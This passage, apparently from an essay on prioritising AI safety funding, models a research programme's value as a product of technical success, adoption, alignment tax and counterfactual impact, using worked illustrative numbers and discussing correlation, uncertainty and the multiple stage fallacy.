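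A funder who expects only careful developers to adopt a technique should therefore prefer research on systems those developers were going to deploy anyway. Trammell recommends something similar, and also suggests policies that increase safety work while capping capability. A cap would keep g low even at a developer that had been holding back.

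## Whether adoption outweighs technical success

Buck Shlegeris lists 40 measures that companies lack the time or appetite for, which suggests that adoption is a bigger obstacle than technical success. Woolf and Johnson (2005) made a similar argument about medicine in *The Break-Even Point*, calculating that a new drug must be much better than an old one, often unrealistically so, to do more good than getting the old one to every patient who needs it. In their two examples, statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, the improved versions did less good than giving the older ones to every such patient would have.

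The same comparison works for a safety technique. Suppose a monitor removes half of the risk wherever it is used (e = 0.5), and developers use it on systems that carry a fifth of the total risk (a = 0.2). It then removes 10% of the total. A perfect monitor with the same adoption would remove 20%, while universal use of the imperfect one would remove 50%. In general, perfecting a technique raises the share of risk it removes to *a*, and universal adoption raises it to *e*, so wider adoption has more potential when e is larger than a. Improving the technique has more potential when it is weak but many developers already use it, for example when e = 0.1 and a = 0.5.

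According to a summary by the physician Kenneth Lin, Woolf and Johnson acknowledge that marketing for new drugs often improves delivery, because it draws doctors' attention to treatment guidelines, and that no improvement is likely to bring delivery close to 100%. But in the monitor example, adoption would only have to double, to 0.4, to do as much good as a perfect monitor.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that technical success is in doubt in AI safety, whereas doctors already had older drugs that worked. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Shlegeris's 40 measures also may not work on systems much more capable than the ones he had in mind.

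### Four meanings of "dominates"

Because the factors multiply, a 10% rise in adoption is worth exactly as much as a 10% rise in technical success. Someone who claims that adoption dominates must therefore mean something else, and there are at least four possibilities:

- Adoption is the lowest factor, so it has the most room to rise.
- A given sum of money raises adoption by a larger proportion than it raises any other factor.
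- Adoption varies the most between research agendas, so it decides how they rank.
- Adoption is the most uncertain factor.

In the illustrative research programme with s = 0.3 and a = 0.2, technical success could rise at most 3.3-fold and adoption at most fivefold. A long shot with s = 0.01 and a = 0.5 could gain up to a hundredfold from technical success but only twofold from adoption. These limits are a weak guide to spending, though, since a factor may be low because it is hard to raise. If the missing 80% of adoption belongs to one reckless developer that ignores outsiders, the fivefold gain is out of reach in practice.

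A funder should compare how much a given sum would raise s with how much it would raise a. As an illustration, suppose $1 million would raise s from 0.30 to 0.33 if spent on research, or a from 0.20 to 0.25 if spent on engineers who help developers install the technique. The research would add 10% to the programme's value, or 150 microdooms, and the engineers would add 25%, or 375. The answer can differ between funders, since a university group may be able to improve a technique but have no contacts at any developer.

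Even where money does more for adoption than for technical success, spending all of it on adoption is a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that technical success grows with research spending raised to the power 0.2, and adoption grows with adoption spending raised to the power 0.4. As long as neither reaches its ceiling, the best split is proportional to the powers, with a third of the money going to research and two thirds to adoption. An even split loses only 3% of the achievable value, while putting 90% into adoption loses 11% and putting 90% into research loses 43%. A funder doesn't need to know the best split exactly, but should avoid neglecting either side.

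Whether adoption or technical success matters more to a ranking of agendas depends on which agendas are on the shortlist. If all of them are ways of training the same company's models at a similar alignment tax, adoption is about the same for each and doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose instead that a funder compares techniques for current models, with technical success (s) between 0.3 and 0.6. Adoption (a) is 0.1 for techniques with a high alignment tax and 0.5 for those with a low one, roughly the base rates for past techniques. Adoption can then change an estimate fivefold, but technical success only twofold. If the funder adds a project to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety and gives it s = 0.005, technical success varies by a factor of 120 across the list and matters far more than adoption.

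### Where the uncertainty comes from

Comparing the uncertainty in s and a takes slightly more mathematics. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the factors are independent, their variances add. A modeller can approximate each factor with a lognormal distribution. If the 90% range runs from L to U, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

ln(U/L) / 3.29

because the range covers 3.29 standard deviations. The constant is the same for every factor, so each factor's share of the variance depends only on the square of ln(U/L).

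To illustrate, a technique for current models might have 90% ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 for technical success and 0.02 to 0.8 for adoption. The upper ends are 6 and 40 times the lower ends. The logarithms of those ratios are 1.79 and 3.69, and their squares are 3.2 and 13.6. Adoption therefore accounts for 13.6 / 16.8 of the variance, or about 81%.

A search for a training method that would make models reliably honest with almost no alignment tax gives almost the opposite result. The search will probably fail, but developers would be quite likely to use the method if it worked.

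| Agenda | 90% range for s | 90% range for a | Variance from s | Variance from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique for current models | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.8 | 19% | 81% |
| Speculative search | 0.001 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 96% | 4% |

The approximation is imperfect because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, while s and a can't exceed 1. It gives adoption of the technique for current models a 3% chance of being above 1. That hardly matters for a rough comparison, but a simulation should cap the values.

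The spread also affects the estimate because the product formula uses the mean of s, not the median. For the speculative search, the median is about 0.017, but the mean is about 0.07 even with values capped at 1, because the distribution includes a small chance of much better odds. A funder who entered the median would undervalue the agenda roughly fourfold.

Uncertainty about a factor is a reason to investigate it before spending, but not in itself a reason to spend on raising it. Suppose the illustrative programme is worth 1,500 microdooms on average and the funder's alternative is worth 900. If adoption (a) is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, the programme is worth either 375 or 2,625. A funder who could find out a in advance would switch to the alternative if it were 0.05, gaining about 260 microdooms on average. If technical success (s) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the programme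 is worth either 1,000 or 2,000. Both beat the alternative, so the funder would gain nothing by finding out s in advance. Adoption may also be easier to investigate. A few conversations with engineers at frontier developers could rule out a technique that nobody there would install, but finding out whether a technique works may require doing the research.

### When risk and adoption move in opposite directions

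The calculation above treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't. Suppose a careful world and a rushed world are equally likely. In the careful world, the risk is 5%, and developers use a working technique on systems that carry 80% of it. In the rushed world, the risk is 25%, and that share is only 10%.

The amount of risk that comes from systems with the technique is the average of 5% × 0.8 and 25% × 0.1, which is 3.25%. Multiplying the average risk (15%) by the average adoption (0.45) instead gives 6.75%. With s = 0.3, e = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the research is worth about 2,400 microdooms, but multiplying the averages gives about 5,100, roughly twice as much. The same mistake led to an almost sixfold error with Greenblatt's risk figures because those for the most and least political will are much further apart.

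The correct calculation is

average of (R × a) = average R × average a + covariance of R and a

The covariance measures how much the two quantities move together. Here it is −3.5 percentage points, because adoption is high where the risk is low.

Splitting the worlds also shows that extra adoption would help most in the rushed one. Raising a by 0.1 covers another 2.5 points of risk there, compared with 0.5 points in the careful world. A funder trying to raise average adoption could easily end up working with companies in the careful world, because they are more willing to listen, and get a fifth of the benefit.

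Researchers probably also have less time in the rushed world. If s is 0.5 in the careful world and 0.1 in the rushed one, multiplying the three averages overstates the value by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.1, because success and adoption are now both higher in the careful world, which partly offsets the other error. But 89% of the research's value then comes from the careful world, so the estimate depends heavily on how likely that world is.

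In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a very careful world in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a slowdown of about a decade. His team gives this or something like it a 5–20% chance, and he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. If the careful world in the example had a 12.5% chance, the midpoint of that range, instead of 50%, and s were the same in both worlds, the rushed world would account for 81% of the research's value. Multiplying the averages would then overstate the value by a little over half.

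Correlation also undermines the percentages in the previous table. Suppose that, for the technique for current models, the logarithms of s and a have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because developers least like the versions that are most likely to work. The total variance drops from 1.55 to 0.94, which is less than adoption's own variance of 1.26, so it no longer makes sense to say that adoption supplies a share of the total. A modeller can still change one factor, adjust the others realistically to match, and record how much the estimate moves.

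### Success at a price

Technical success and the alignment tax depend on each other, because a technique may work only if the developer accepts a high tax. Kokotajlo compares this to building a car, which can't be made safe without spending money on features like seat belts and airbags. He thinks developers probably can't build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed, because they may have to stop several times and restart some training with a different design.

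He thinks a few months of delay probably wouldn't be enough. Even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research, though he finds success plausible if the decade also produced trustworthy AIs that could help with the research. These are one person's guesses, but they show that whether alignment research succeeds depends on how long developers will wait.

A researcher at Anthropic starts instead with what developers will accept. Understanding AI systems deeply could take many years, and the researcher argues that nobody can count on waiting that long, given competition, sparse regulation and the benefits of powerful AI. The researcher's plan, called Bumpers, relies on detecting misalignment in early systems. This may be less certain to work than deep understanding, but developers might have time to use it.

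A research value model should therefore use a curve that gives the chance of success at each level of alignment tax. The table combines an illustrative curve with adoption from the threshold formula, using a median W of 5% and σ = 1.

| Alignment tax | Chance that a technique works at this tax or less | Adoption at this tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.08 |
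| 100% | 70% | 0.001 |

Let T be the lowest tax at which the technique works. The developer uses it only if T is no more than W, so

s × a = P(T ≤ W)

T has a 5% chance of being 1%, a 15% chance of being 5%, and so on down the table. Multiplying each chance by the adoption in its row and adding the products gives 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.001, or about 0.15.

Asking two experts separately can give a very different answer. A researcher asked whether the technique will ever work would say 70%. A manager asked whether the company would install it, imagining a tax of 1%, would say 95%. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.67, which is more than four times too high because the researcher and the manager have different versions of the technique in mind.

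s × a would rise from 0.15 to 0.24 either if engineers halved the tax in every row or if campaigners doubled the median W. The engineers' work could count as technical success, because it makes a low-tax working technique more likely, or as adoption, because it makes a working technique acceptable to more developers. The dispute over which factor dominates is therefore partly about how to classify such work.

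### A cheap technique against a strong one

A technique with a higher tax can also be more effective. For example, a modest technique might remove 20% of the risk for a 1% tax, while a strong one removes 60% for a 10% tax. Both have R = 10%, s = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and e already allows for any extra deployment they encourage. The table gives their value in microdooms, again with σ = 1 and illustrative numbers.

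| Median W | Modest technique, 1% tax | Strong technique, 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 100 |
| 3% | 2,590 | 1,030 |
| 6.3% | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| 10% | 2,970 | 4,500 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 6,800 |

The modest technique is worth more when the median W is below about 6.3%, because so few developers would accept the strong one. Above that, the strong technique is worth more. Nearly every developer would already use the modest one, so a higher W adds almost nothing to its value, while the strong one keeps gaining users.

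The median W at which the ranking flips depends heavily on σ. With σ = 2.3, the value that fitted the rough base rates for low-tax and high-tax techniques, it flips at only about 1.2%. A wider spread makes a developer more likely to accept the strong technique's tax and less likely to accept the modest one's. At a median W of 3%, a funder who assumes σ = 1 should therefore choose the modest technique, while one who assumes σ = 2.3 should choose the strong one.

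That result overstates the value of the strong technique if W is spread out because careful developers will accept a high tax and reckless ones only a very low one. The developers that accept the 10% tax would then account for little of the risk, as in the earlier example with one reckless developer.

A low enough value for technical success can prevent the flip altogether. If the strong technique had s = 0.1 instead of 0.3, s × e would be 0.06 for both techniques. The modest one always has at least as much adoption, so it would be the better choice at every W. The strong technique can be the better choice only if its s × e is higher and W is high enough.

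### More than one way to succeed

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* against estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of the six, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets had it at 74%.

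Yudkowsky identifies three faults in this kind of reasoning:

- People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having gone well.
- They overlook other ways to reach the outcome.
- They give middling probabilities to every stage, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

All three could affect an estimate of adoption. Suppose a modeller splits adoption into five conditions: a developer hears of the technique, believes in it, can afford it, assigns engineers to it and keeps it running. With 0.7 for each, adoption is 0.17. But a developer that has heard of a technique, believes in it and can afford it will probably assign the engineers. If the conditional chances are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, adoption is 0.34, twice as high. (All of these are illustrative.)

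Several people who replied to Yudkowsky thought that he had identified real mistakes but hadn't shown that breaking a problem into stages is itself a mistake. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters broke problems into stages all the time. The Trump example is weak evidence on its own, since an outcome with a 2% chance should happen about once in 50 times.

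Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman's response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes the three faults as a way to "screw up predictive modeling". After discussion of his original estimate, he had already made a new model that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Leaving out such steps is sensible when estimating adoption too, because a near-certain step adds little information and gives the estimator another chance to guess too low.

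Judging the whole chain at once has the opposite bias. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Daniel Kahneman's account of studies in which people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen. They started from the probability of a single event and didn't lower it enough. Someone who thinks each of four factors is about 0.8 may think the plan will probably work, although the product is 0.41. A modeller can guard against both biases by estimating adoption both as a whole and in steps, then finding out why the answers differ.

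Overlooked alternatives need more thought because they can push an estimate either way. If laws or insurers might require developers to adopt a technique, the modeller should add those routes to adoption. For example, if voluntary adoption is 0.2 and each of the other two routes covers a tenth of whatever remains, total adoption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.35.

This research is worth less if a different technique might do the same job. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another technique would have removed the same risk at the same developers. The world is safer for having both, but this programme's contribution falls by 30%, and c should include that loss. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies fully to estimates of the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, but ignoring alternatives can easily make estimates of the value of one piece of research too high.

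### The numbers are invented

Most of the inputs to these calculations are guesses, and a precise-looking result can hide that. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was much more worried about people who trust tenuous, oversimplified models than about underconfident people.

A funder can often make a decision without a precise value for adoption. If the other factors are the same as in the illustrative programme, a programme is worth 7,500 microdooms multiplied by a, so it beats an alternative worth 900 microdooms if a is above 0.12. The funder then only has to judge whether a is likely to be above 0.12, which is much easier than choosing a number. The rough base rate for techniques with a low alignment tax is 0.5, well above this threshold. For techniques with a high alignment tax it is 0.1, slightly below the threshold, so they would need closer study.

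Working backwards doesn't help when a funder compares many projects, because the top of the list still tends to include projects whose value was overestimated. Suppose projects' true values are spread lognormally, and the errors in the estimates are independent of those values and equally widely spread. If a project's estimate is 16 times the typical value, the best guess for its true value is only 4 times the typical value. If most of the error comes from adoption, as in the example where it accounts for 81% of the variance, the estimate for the top project probably overstates its adoption, so the funder should check that first.

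Funders who write down no numbers still act on guesses, so they shouldn't abandon the model just because its inputs are invented. But if the decision changes whenever an input moves within its plausible range, a funder should lose confidence in the model and use cheaper tests instead, such as paying for a small trial at one developer.

### Counting the same obstacle twice

Modellers can underestimate adoption by counting part of the alignment tax twice. This happens if they multiply political feasibility by a separate probability that the developer will accept the tax, because political feasibility, as Redwood Research uses the term, already reflects part of the tax.

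Suppose, for illustration, that a measure has a 20% tax. With a median W of 5% and σ = 1, the threshold formula gives it a 0.08 chance of adoption. An adviser who knows about the tax puts the measure's feasibility at 0.10. Multiplying the two counts the tax twice and gives 0.008, less than a tenth of the adviser's estimate. The modeller could instead ask how likely the company would be to accept the measure if it had no tax. If the adviser answers 0.50, the estimated chance of adoption is about 0.04. This is still below the adviser's direct estimate of 0.10, and the gap is worth discussing because either the adviser expects a higher W or the threshold formula is wrong for this company.

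People can make a similar mistake with risk weights. Someone who knows that a reckless developer accounts for 80% of the risk might guess a = 0.2, then multiply by 0.2 again to reflect the careful developers' small share. The result, 0.04, is a fifth of the correct value.

The best way to avoid counting the same obstacle twice is to define each factor as conditional on the ones before it. For example, the adoption factor would be the share of the risk to which developers will apply the technique, given that the research has succeeded and the technique removes half of the risk where they use it. Asking for a written list of the obstacles behind each number also helps, because a reader can then cross out any duplicates.

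### What companies might accept later

Shlegeris found it healthy to spend time looking at safety from an AI company's point of view, partly because staff at those companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But he fears that it biased him towards finding the best uses of weak influence, rather than looking for ways to change how developers handle catastrophic danger.

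The objection is right about any estimate that treats today's W as permanent. Suppose a technique has a 20% tax and the median W is 5%, which gives adoption of 0.08. Suppose also, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an accident or an international agreement raises the median W to 40%, which would raise adoption to 0.76. Expected adoption is then 0.22, and about 70% of it comes from that unlikely change. A funder who considered only what companies would accept now would undervalue the technique by a factor of more than 2.5.

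A fall in the counterfactual share takes away much of that advantage. After a frightening accident, governments and companies would probably spend much more on safety, and somebody else might develop the technique quickly. If c is 0.5 while W stays low and falls to 0.1 after the jump, allowing for the jump raises the technique's value by only about 16%. Expensive techniques are therefore the best candidates for early work if the research would take too long to do after attitudes changed. If a well-funded team could finish it in six months, the funder might do better to wait.

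*Ten people on the inside* recommends working now on techniques that developers can use on a low budget. That aim was also an important motive for Redwood Research's work on AI control. It is a good default for a researcher with no influence over companies, but a poor rule for the whole field, because some people can influence what companies and governments will accept. Their work would have no value in an estimate that held W fixed.

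Raising W can also achieve less than expected. Shlegeris warns that a company's extra motivation can go into safety theatre or unrelated problems unless someone carefully directs it towards useful measures. Suppose a campaign doubles the median safety budget from 5% to 10%. Adoption of a useful technique with a 10% tax would then rise from 0.24 to 0.50. If half of the extra budget went to measures that only look good, the median budget for useful ones would be 7.5%, and adoption would reach 0.39.
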